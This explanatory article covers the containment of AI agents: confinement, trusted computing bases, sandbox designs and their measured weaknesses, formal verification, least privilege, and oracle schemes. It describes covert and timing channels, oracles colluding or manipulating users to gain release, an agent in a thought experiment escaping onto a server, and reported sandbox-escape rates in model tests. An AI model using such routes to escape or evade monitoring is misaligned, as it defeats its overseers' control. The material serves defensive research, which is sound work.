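# Containment of dangerous AI agents, and what impossibility results say about agents that modify themselves

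## What containment means and what it assumes

Containment means limiting what an AI agent can affect or communicate by means that do not depend on the agent's goodwill. Examples include running the agent on a computer with no network connection, or giving it access to one folder and blocking the rest of the disk. Computer scientists worked on the same problem for ordinary programs in the early 1970s under the name confinement, and AI safety writers later called it boxing. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore identify two central difficulties in boxing: keeping the AI from interacting with the world, and keeping it from persuading a person to let it out.

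An AI agent is an AI model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a text file summarising what recent emails say about an event. The model calls an email search, reads the results, and calls a program that writes the file. The model is usually a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary software reads that text, picks out the request for a tool and runs the tool. Most containment is done by this software, or by other software and hardware between the model's output and anything the output could change.

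Engineers have spent decades developing ways to confine programs. Logicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and some writers on AI take those proofs to show that confinement must fail, especially for an agent that can modify itself. Judging that claim requires some terms from both engineering and logic.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) named the problem in a three-page paper, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Even if the customer's computer stops the service from reading anything it has no permission to read, the service can still harm the customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by leaking the customer's data to that owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, though the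 customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence for a claim. A leak generally leaves no sign, but he saw hope of preventing leaks by technical means. He wanted a method that would work on any program, including one that tries to get around it. The program need not run well under confinement, or at all, as long as it cannot leak.

The simplest rule that prevents leaks is total isolation, which means the confined program calls no other program and keeps no memory between runs. If it kept memory, it could store the data and hand it over when its owner next called it. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because programs constantly make requests to the operating system, and even innocent-looking requests can carry information. Confinement itself allows the program to call other programs if the customer either trusts them or confines them too. It also allows outputs, even ones that reach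 the program's owner, if the customer controls what goes into them. For instance, the owner needs to send a bill, and the program could encode secrets in the amount. Restricting the bill's format limits the possible leak to a few bits or tens of bits. If the customer calculates the bill from a published price list, the program can't influence the amount and the leak disappears.

A channel is any route by which information or influence passes between the confined program and the outside. Lampson sorted channels into storage, such as a file that one program writes and another reads; legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's use; and covert channels, which were not meant for communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine, which other programs can observe. Blocking a covert channel like that may mean slowing the program down, so he also offered the less demanding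 option of limiting how much can leak and accepting that amount. His scheme requires someone to list every channel, but he doubted that any rigorous method would identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson wrote that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone can impose when the program runs. The customer does not have to understand the service, read its code or guess what it will do. This makes containment attractive for AI agents, whose models are hard to interpret. But the condition about memory is hard to apply to them, because many agents keep notes from one task to the next. Anyone who applies the 1973 rules to such an agent has to wipe the notes between users or count them as another channel.

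### The trusted computing base

Lampson's customer could confine everything except the supervisor, the core of the operating system that shares the machine among programs, so the customer had to trust it. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for the containment to hold. The entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, mentions hardware, firmware and software but not people. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a design for running agents that alter themselves, includes the host operating system, the Python interpreter, the storage system and the human operator who approves an action. The operator should be included if an AI might persuade them to let it out.

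*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates how much a guarantee of containment can depend on. The system runs an entire agent, including its memory, its tools and any programs it starts, inside a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) and passes all its outside effects through one monitor. However the agent behaves, the system guarantees that every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nothing outside ever observes an effect the monitor has refused.

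This rests on three assumptions: the monitored channels are the only channels, the host machine and the monitor work correctly, and the company that supplies the model does not collude with an attacker. Hempel and colleagues need the third assumption because they want to support the strongest commercial models, which run on the supplier's own computers, so one connection has to leave the box. Running the model inside the box removes that assumption. They treat covert channels and escapes from the virtual machine as out of scope. These assumptions are reasonable for the purpose, but they mean that "however the agent behaves" covers only behaviour through channels that somebody has thought of.

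### Prediction, enforcement and alignment

People arguing about containment often conflate three questions that have separate answers: whether the agent will do harm (prediction), whether some mechanism can block a given action no matter what attempts it (enforcement), and whether the agent aims at harm (alignment).

An agent can do harm without bad aims, either by mistake or because an attacker planted instructions in a web page it reads (a prompt injection). Even an agent with very bad aims does no harm if it lacks the means. An operator can also block the deletion of a file without predicting whether the agent would try to delete it. Lampson's two injuries differ in whether they call for prediction or enforcement.Knowing whether the service will perform as advertised requires prediction, and he thought it needed certification. Preventing the leak requires enforcement, and he thought careful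 engineering might achieve it.

Training a model never to do something is alignment work, and it gives only statistical assurance, which depends on the inputs the model receives. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly denies forbidden requests 99% of the time, where an attacker would look for the other 1%. The researchers prefer to build on deterministic mechanisms, and they doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on probabilistic ones.

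Enforcement has a weakness of its own, which is that somebody must decide what to block, and a harmful action can look just like a useful one. Hempel and colleagues therefore separate confinement, which makes every effect wait for the monitor, from authorization, the decision about which effects to let through. The first follows from their assumptions. The second they can only measure. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with planted attacks, their system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent still completed 85.1% of its legitimate tasks. A stricter setting, which refused whatever the written policy did not clearly allow, left the attack rate about where it was and completed only 42.7%. (Refusing everything would presumably do wonders for the first number.)

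### Why testing an agent may need containment

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) use a story to argue against testing an agent first and containing it only if the tests go badly. In the story, developers train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), here a system as capable as one of the smartest humans, to play Super Mario Brothers. Its only objective is a high score.

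The agent explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, which human players have used to skip levels and jump to the victory screen. To the agent, these bugs are as much a part of the world as electricity is of ours. It uses them to raise the score to the largest number the game can hold, 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, or about 2.1 billion. But that limit might apply only to the game, and the machine running it might allow a higher score, so the agent starts exploring the machine. By the end it is running on a server somewhere, has perhaps discovered the internet, and may try to raise the scores in other games of Mario.

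This thought experiment includes no probabilities, and it assumes an agent capable enough to get from one stage to the next. It is useful because nobody in it is malicious, including the agent. Knowing that the agent cares only about points would not have told the developers what it would do. They find out how capable it is by running it, which is also when the trouble happens. So the tests that would show whether testing is safe are "not necessarily safe themselves", as Babcock and colleagues write.

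They ask more of containment than Lampson did, because his customer only wanted to keep a secret, while a tester also wants to learn something. Besides preventing unauthorised tampering, a container has to protect the developers' observations, so that a log or debugger shows the computation that took place and not one the agent would like them to see. Their full list of requirements includes others, such as a clean reset after each test.

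### What an agent can change about itself

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own code, weights, instructions, stored memory or tools that alters its later behaviour. Researchers who build such agents tend to define it more narrowly. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, count only lasting changes that the agent bases on its own experience and makes to perform better. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, exclude an agent that only appends every interaction to a memory store. These exclusions don't suit containment, because a note that an agent stores for no particular reason can still change its later behaviour.

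| What the agent changes | What it consists of | How the computer treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program around the model, including the loop that calls it | Program |
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine the model's output | Data |
| Prompts and memory files | Text that the model reads before it responds | Data |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call, including ones it wrote itself | Program |
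| Plans | Written steps, or a workflow that the computer executes directly | Data in the first case, program in the second |

Lin and colleagues draw the distinction in the last row between a plain-language recipe, which only influences the model's reasoning, and an executable graph of steps, which controls what runs when. The other rows also have working examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Voyager, an agent in the game Minecraft that writes small programs, tests them and stores them as skills, while its underlying model stays the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers "hyperagents", in which a single editable program holds both the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications, so the agent can also change how it modifies itself.

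Weights used to change only when engineers ran a training process. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model with 27 billion weights do household tasks in a text simulation and examine its own record between stretches of work. It found that in about a third of its steps, its reply hit the length limit before reaching any action. It traced this to a pattern in its internal activity, changed one block of weights in an early layer, and kept the edit after comparing the edited and unedited versions on held-out practice tasks. On fresh tasks, the edited agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% before the edit. It kept only one edit over four rounds of this process. The gain is small, but it required neither a training run nor a person. Lin and colleagues had described weight changes as irreversible because nobody can roll them back precisely.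 In this experiment, failed edits left the agent exactly as it had been, so whether a weight change can be reversed seems to depend on how it is made and recorded.

The right-hand column of the table matters because computers can guard the line between program and data. A processor executes instructions, which read and write everything else in memory. The no-execute bit marks a region of memory so that the processor won't run anything stored there, and a companion rule keeps a program from running memory that it can also write to. Christodorescu and colleagues cite both as examples of protection that works the same way every time. These protections can stop a program from executing instructions it has just written, but they don't prevent changes to weights, prompts or memory files, because the processor never executes those. Fan and colleagues' agent changed its behaviour without any change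 to the software that runs the model.

Text that the processor treats as data can also act as a program for the model. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page in the same form. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares this with the way ordinary computers keep code and data in one memory, though only as an illustration, and its formal proof does not use the comparison. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with web browsers, which load new code with nearly every page. Browsers check where the code came from and isolate it from the rest. When an agent receives new instructions, their origin is hard to establish and the isolation is missing or unreliable. A container that watches only for new code will therefore miss much of what can change an agent.

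### Turing machines and the halting problem

The idea that program and data are interchangeable is older than electronic computers. Alan Turing relied on it in 1936 to show that no mechanical method can answer certain mathematical questions, which required him to define a mechanical method exactly.

Turing's answer was an imaginary device, the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry describes it as having an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules fixes every step. For each state and scanned symbol, it gives the symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and the next state. Two rules are enough for a complete machine. In state 1, on a blank square, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2, on a blank square,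 it writes 1, moves right and goes to state 1. On a blank tape, this machine prints 010101 and keeps alternating forever. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that some Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step method. If they are right, no computer, however fast, can do a task that no Turing machine can do.

Turing also designed a universal machine, which can do the work of any other. One region of its tape holds the other machine's table of rules, in code, and a second region holds a running record of what that machine would be doing. The universal machine treats both as symbols to copy, compare and erase, so the other machine's program is data for the universal machine. In much the same way, a model's weights determine what the model does but are data for the software that runs it.

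A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time, for every case. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable. Whether a given program will ever stop on a given input is not, and this is the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof in a paragraph. Suppose someone had written a checker that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program would stop. Now write a new program, *q*, that uses the checker:

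- *q* takes the text of some program *p* and asks the checker whether *p* would stop if it received its own text as input.
- If the answer is yes, *q* goes into an endless loop.
- If the answer is no, *q* stops at once.

When *q* is given its own text, it loops forever if the checker's answer is that *q* stops, and it stops if the answer is that *q* never stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Strachey (1965) published an even shorter version in a letter to a journal, using a routine that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of the result.

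(The 1936 paper does not in fact contain this argument, or the phrase "halting problem". Turing's machines run for ever by design, and he proved the undecidability of related questions, among them whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar proof to Stephen Kleene in 1952 and the name to Martin Davis in 1958, but think it fair enough to give Turing qualified credit.)

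The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs can still be settled by inspection. The two-rule machine above, for example, clearly never stops. Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, which is why it appears in arguments about verifying AI. Both theorems concern prediction. Someone can make sure a program stops within an hour by cutting the power, without knowing what it would have done if left alone. This will also stop some programs that would have produced a good answer in two hours.

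## Software sandboxes

A sandbox lets a program use only the resources on a list and blocks everything else. It can be a few rules that the operating system applies to one program, or a complete virtual computer with its own operating system. The designs differ mainly in how much of the host (the real computer and its software) the program can reach. This matters because a flaw in any part it can reach may let it escape.

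### From the agent's request to the check

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, follow an agent through a task in which a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The task takes one network connection and one file, so it passes most of the places where a sandbox can check something. In a sandboxed agent, the steps are roughly these:

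1. The runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's message, descriptions of the available tools, and stored notes such as the user's location.
2. The model returns text that names the weather tool and its arguments. The runtime parses this text and can refuse the call.
3. If it doesn't refuse, it starts the tool. The tool is also an ordinary program and can't operate the network card by itself. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether this program may open a connection.
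4. The connection leaves through a firewall or proxy, which looks for the destination on a list and drops the connection if it isn't there.
5. The runtime adds the forecast to the text that the model reads, and the model's next reply names the spreadsheet tool.
6. The spreadsheet tool makes a system call to create the file, and the kernel checks the location against the tool's permissions. Many sandboxes make only one working folder visible, so the tool has no way to refer to the rest of the disk.

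Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls and the runtime to a kernel. But a real kernel runs at a higher privilege level than the programs it checks, and the processor stops those programs from altering it. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, and in all of them the code that controls access to files runs at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. One of the four, OpenClaw, can also modify its own code, so it could change a check inside its runtime. A check in the kernel or at the firewall stays the same whichever version of the agent makes the request. Written instructions to leave certain files alone are weaker than any of these checks, since they only influence what the model writes.

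*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that administer Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of computers. The design assumes that an attacker already controls every choice the agent makes. Its firewall blocks all connections except address lookups and those to one model provider and a gateway. It lists outside services by name because their numerical addresses change. The agent cannot reach the cluster's controls directly. Its requests go through the gateway to separate tool servers, which hold the passwords. Rules can also depend on the content of a request. For example, a rule can allow an agent to change how many copies of a program are running but not to set the number to zero. The cluster's own control server enforces this rule, so it applies even to requests that bypass the gateway.

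The requests a sandbox should check depend on the kind of agent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that operate a web browser. ceLLMate checks the requests the browser sends to websites and ignores the clicks that lead to them, because nothing on a website's server changes until a request arrives.

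A sandbox that protects the host does not necessarily protect anyone else. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers and distinguishes its boundary with the host from its boundary with other machines. A perfect boundary with the host would stop an agent from deleting the user's photographs, but the agent could still send the project it is working on to a stranger. SideKernel has a switch that cuts off all outside traffic except to the model's provider. It also keeps the user's login outside the sandbox, where a small proxy adds it to each request to the provider, so the agent can use the account without holding the credentials.

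### Language runtimes and operating-system restrictions

The thinnest boundary is inside a language runtime, a program that executes code written for it. Examples include the Java virtual machine and runtimes for WebAssembly, a compact instruction format. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions the surrounding program gives it. If none of those functions opens files, it has no way to request a file.

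The sandboxed code shares the host's kernel and often runs in the same process as the program that started it. The operator has to trust the kernel, the runtime (including the part that translates code into machine instructions) and every function passed into the sandbox. This kind of sandbox uses few computing resources but limits what an agent can do. Coding agents typically use a command line, compilers and package managers, and many of those don't run in a language runtime. One of the products Prasakis lists, pctx, therefore combines a JavaScript runtime with a container.

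Operating-system restrictions let an agent keep its ordinary tools but limit what the kernel allows those tools to do. On Linux, Landlock limits which files a program can open, and seccomp limits which system calls it can make. Seatbelt applies similar rules on macOS. According to Prasakis, the sandboxes that come with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build all rely on such restrictions or on language runtimes.

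A restricted program still shares the host's kernel, its installed software and any files the rules leave open. The kernel enforces the rules, so the whole kernel has to work correctly. The program runs at close to its normal speed. Most of the difficulty is in writing rules that are strict enough to protect the host without making builds fail for no obvious reason. Prasakis declines to rank Seatbelt against designs with a separate kernel. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also enforces a detailed policy there, and whether the sharing or the policy matters more depends on the attack.

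### Containers and user-space kernels

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. It can also limit their memory and processor time. Programs inside usually can't see what else is running on the machine, but their system calls go to the same kernel that the rest of the machine uses. Containers are popular largely because most Linux software runs in them unchanged and starts quickly.

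That convenience requires trusting a great deal of kernel code. Docker, the best-known container software, blocked 44 of more than 300 system calls by default in a 2017 count by Wan and colleagues. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found that a 2026 Docker release allows 361 system calls unconditionally. Each of these calls runs kernel code that has to handle any input safely.

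gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that does a kernel's job. When the agent's tool makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and works out the answer itself, turning to the host's kernel only when it has to. Its filter allows 84 kinds of system call to the host. The sandboxed program still shares the host's kernel, but through a much smaller opening. The operator has to trust gVisor and the kernel code behind those 84 calls. Programs that make many system calls slow down, as Podala Narasimha notes, and a program that needs a kernel feature gVisor lacks gets an error message.

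### Virtual machines and microVMs

In a virtual machine, the agent's programs run on their own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the disk, the network card and other devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with nearly everything optional removed, so it starts faster and the monitor has less to imitate. Amazon runs its customers' code in microVMs using a monitor called Firecracker, and Kata Containers runs each group of containers in its own small virtual machine.

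The guest shares the physical processor and memory with the host, and it reaches the host's kernel only through the monitor. The operator doesn't need to trust the guest kernel, since an agent that controlled it completely would still be inside. The monitor, the processor's support for virtual machines and the parts of the host's kernel that the monitor uses all have to work. (An operator unwilling to share even the processor needs dedicated hardware, which is a form of physical confinement.)

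Each virtual machine needs memory for a second kernel and time to start it. Podala Narasimha describes a Kubernetes project that keeps a pool of sandboxes already running, because giving every session a fresh sandbox is practical only if one is available quickly. Sharing files or network ports across the virtual machine's boundary also requires explicit setup.

Nobody seems to have measured the overhead of all five layers under the same conditions. Podala Narasimha reports no overhead measurements, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't time the engines. The figures in Rashidi's survey come from separate systems, each with its own tests. IsolateGPT, which separates the third-party apps an agent uses, added less than 30% to the running time of most queries. DeltaBox can return a sandbox to an earlier state in under ten milliseconds because it stores only what has changed. This can undo an agent's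 mistakes inside the sandbox, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark.

### A comparison of five engines

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products for running AI-written code: three microVMs, gVisor and a container product. They ran each with its default settings on the same server and collected six kinds of evidence:

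- how much of the host's kernel the engine (the part that does the isolating) uses
- how many details of the host a program inside can read
- which further protections the operator can add
- how many security flaws the public record lists
- how soon fixes reach users
- whether anyone publicly tests the engine around the clock with random malformed inputs, a technique called fuzzing

They did not combine these into a ranking, because operators worry about different things. The table gives their main figures. The observed system calls come from a small data-analysis script they ran a hundred times in each sandbox.

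| Engine | Type | Kinds of host system call observed | Kinds its filter allows | Host details readable, of 28 | Published flaws, May 2024 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 25 | No filter | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 8 | Not counted | 1 | 2 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 2 | 3 |
| runc | Container | 62 | No filter | 10 | 4 |

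The types of sandbox rank in the expected order on both observed system calls and readable details. The ten details readable from the container include the processor's model, the total memory and the serial numbers of the disks, and most are readable because the container shares the host's kernel. The difference between Cloud Hypervisor's one readable detail and gVisor's two means little, because Cloud Hypervisor's depends on a setting that the operator can change and gVisor's come from files it doesn't yet imitate properly.

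The five engines had 11 published flaws between them in two years, while the Linux kernel had about 3,500. A container exposes its host to every kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. gVisor puts most of those flaws out of reach, and with a microVM they mainly affect the guest kernel. This is a strong argument for a separate kernel of some kind, but the flaw counts in the last column can't rank the engines. libkrun has no published flaws but also no public fuzzing, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its zero as missing evidence and leave it unranked. Firecracker allows the fewest system calls and still had two flaws, which shows that restricting system calls limits how much code an agent can reach but doesn't make that code correct. Only gVisor has continuous public fuzzing, so none of the microVMs combines stronger separation with equally thorough public testing.

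Some of the largest differences came from how products used their engines, rather than from the type of engine. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's recent fixes came out months before the announcement. But a product built on an engine has to adopt the new version, and two of the five products had kept the same version for more than a year. The container product also blocked five of seven extra protections that an operator might want to add, although its engine supports all seven. The sample included only one container product, so it is hard to say how a more carefully configured one would have done.

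The comparison assumes a single operator who runs untrusted code on machines they own and trust. It leaves out attacks by one customer on another. It also leaves out side channels, in which information leaks through effects such as timing, so it does not measure Lampson's covert channels.

These figures describe engines, while tests of AI models measure the models' behavior. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, calls this a lower tendency to escape. Because that tendency is a property of the model, the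 improvement is evidence about alignment, not about how well an ordinary sandbox would hold against a model that did try to escape.

### How many people use a sandbox

Sandboxes protect only the people who turn them on. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) never had. Among the 35, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

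Prasakis calls the survey informal and warns against generalising from it. The respondents came from a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of them worked in security. Such people probably use sandboxes more than most, so the share among all users could well be lower. But some agents come with a sandbox, and respondents may not have counted it.

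The 33 people with experience of sandboxes complained mostly about ordinary nuisances. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. SideKernel gives up some protection to avoid these problems. It automatically shares the folder the user is working in, and the agent can edit or destroy anything there. Any sandbox for a coding agent has to make some concession like this, since an agent that can't change the code isn't much use, but some designs hold the changes back until the user accepts them. In a test of 23 convenience features, SideKernel and Docker's sandbox each had 19 and three others had 12. Prasakis wrote both the test and SideKernel.

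### What a verified kernel guarantees

Every layer depends on trusted software, and testing can only show that the software worked on the inputs tested. In formal verification, an engineer writes a specification, which states mathematically what the program must do, and then a proof that the code meets it on every input the specification covers. A proof checker, itself a program, checks each step of the proof. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) describes the result as showing that a class of bugs is absent from a program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, since the proof concerns only one program.

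The best-known formally verified software for containment is seL4, a small kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. If the effort grew in proportion, verifying Firecracker's roughly 85,000 lines the same way would take about two million lines of proof and nearly 200 person-years, which helps explain why most sandboxes run on unverified software.

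AI is making this work much cheaper. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs that made the property false. The model doesn't have to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, however plausible, and that the checker is small and itself verified. People have to trust only the checker and the specification.

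Most of a proof's limits come from its specification. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of processors, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No amount of testing could guarantee this. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it doesn't show that the programs give correct answers.

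A verified kernel has similar limits. If its specification says that a program can open only the files it has permission for, the proof guarantees that the code enforces this. The proof assumes that the processor works correctly, and that the compiler does too unless further proofs cover it. Information may still leak through timing if the specification doesn't cover it. A small kernel like seL4 also leaves out much of what an agent needs, such as a file system, and the software that provides these features needs its own proofs.

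A proof that a kernel is correct doesn't cover how its permissions are configured. A correct kernel will give an agent access to the wrong folder if somebody configured it that way. Configuration therefore belongs in the trusted computing base. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example in which a misconfiguration left test environments connected to the open internet.

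## Designs that restrict what the agent can do

A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can affect. Other designs give the agent fewer actions, or less reason to use them. An operator can remove tools, allow the agent only to answer questions, restrict its answers to a short list of options, or reward it over such a short period that it gains nothing from long plans. Most of these ideas are older than today's agents, and their proposers usually had in mind a machine far more intelligent than its operators.

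### Least-privilege permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its task requires. For the weather spreadsheet task, an agent doesn't need the other tools that Pirch and colleagues describe, such as those for sending email, querying a calendar and running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), so the operator would disconnect them. Disconnecting the shell matters most, because an agent with shell access can start almost any other program and so gains most of the other permissions too.

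Operators can't easily tell in advance which permissions a task requires. Many agents use skills, which are written descriptions of how to achieve some goal. The model chooses its tools as it follows a skill, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls in different contexts, and an operator can't work out the necessary permissions by reading it. Some skills also include their own programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. An agent that can install skills can widen its own permissions, so the permission to install is one of the first to withhold.

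Permissions can also be dangerous together even when each is safe alone. An agent that can both read private files and send email can leak the files, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions. Strictly speaking, the operator therefore has to assess every possible set of tools, and twenty tools can form more than a million sets.

### Oracles

The strictest form of least privilege leaves an agent with no tools at all. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, use the name Oracle AI for an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They examine several ways of controlling one and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

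A boxed oracle can still cause harm through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the box is otherwise perfect, and point out that a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might still trick, bribe or blackmail its users, or give answers whose effects lead indirectly to its release. In their model, the oracle chooses one output from a list, at least one output on the list would eventually free it, and freedom earns the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore choose an output that frees it. They deliberately assume this hardest case, without estimating how likely it is that such an output exists, because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

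In the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom defended oracles by arguing that a wise user could ask questions that make later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but without an oracle would presumably have built a dangerous AI that acts on the world directly. This is a good reason to build an oracle first, but it gives less assurance that people will stop there. Developers have since routinely connected question-answering models to tools.

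### Counting the possible answers

If the danger is in an AI's answers, an operator can allow fewer of them. Yampolskiy proposed such a restriction in 2012. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) lists its parts: a ranking of levels of communication by how much information they share, a protocol meant to prevent hidden messages, and a category of "safe questions", which people could answer themselves given far more time or computing power. At the strict end of the ranking, the AI can only pick from a few fixed options.

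One yes-or-no answer allows two messages, and ten answers allow 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. A page of text has about 3,000 characters. If each can be any of 30 symbols, the page allows 30<sup>3000</sup> messages, a number with more than 4,400 digits. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit (one yes-or-no choice) per letter. At that rate, the page still allows 2<sup>3000</sup> messages, a number with 904 digits.

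The difference matters because people can check a short list. At a minute each, one person could go through all 1,024 possible answers in about 17 hours and decide beforehand how to respond to each, which nobody could do for every possible page of text. Ten bits are also too few to hold an argument, a flattering letter or a working computer program, so the AI can't win its reader over with its choice of words.

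But the count doesn't limit the effects of an answer. If an engineer asks whether a reactor design is safe, the answer "yes" is a single bit, and the engineer may build the reactor because of it. The AI can still steer its reader by giving the false answer. The count is also correct only if the answer is the only channel. If the AI could choose in which second of a minute to reply, each yes or no would become one of 120 messages, and ten replies would allow about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. The timing of replies is one of Lampson's covert channels, and releasing every answer at a fixed time would close it.

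Armstrong and O'Rourke call their version a low-bandwidth oracle. They suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. Even if the estimate is right, safe answers can combine into an unsafe one. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. Otherwise, the two oracles could collude on a harmful answer, each giving a half that is harmless by itself.

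A single oracle can also spread a message over several answers if its reward depends on how all of them turn out. For example, an oracle rewarded for ten answers together can plan a ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider it crucial that the reward be episodic, which means that the oracle pursues only the reward for its next answer and so has no reason to coordinate its answers.

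Low-bandwidth oracles can still answer useful questions. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle chooses from a list of the companies on a stock exchange, naming the one whose shares it expects to do best over the next week. Its reward is 1 if that company comes first, 0 if it comes last, and evenly spaced values for the ranks in between. But investors may buy the shares because the oracle named them, which could affect the result. The best questions are therefore those whose right answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. If the question is which research project to fund, the operators can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice does.

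Yampolskiy later became more pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he reports general agreement that methods which limit what a superintelligence can do are temporary measures at best. Babcock and colleagues also think containment is not a long-term solution, but they value it as a way to test an AI while developers work on its goals.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length and changes what the oracle can gain from them. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward as soon as it has answered, and people read the answer only after that. Now and then, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. They write the reward as

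R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o)

I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity being estimated, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer is the oracle's true expectation of F. A common choice is −(F − o)<sup>2</sup>. The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it gets no reward for manipulating a reader, even if the manipulation works.

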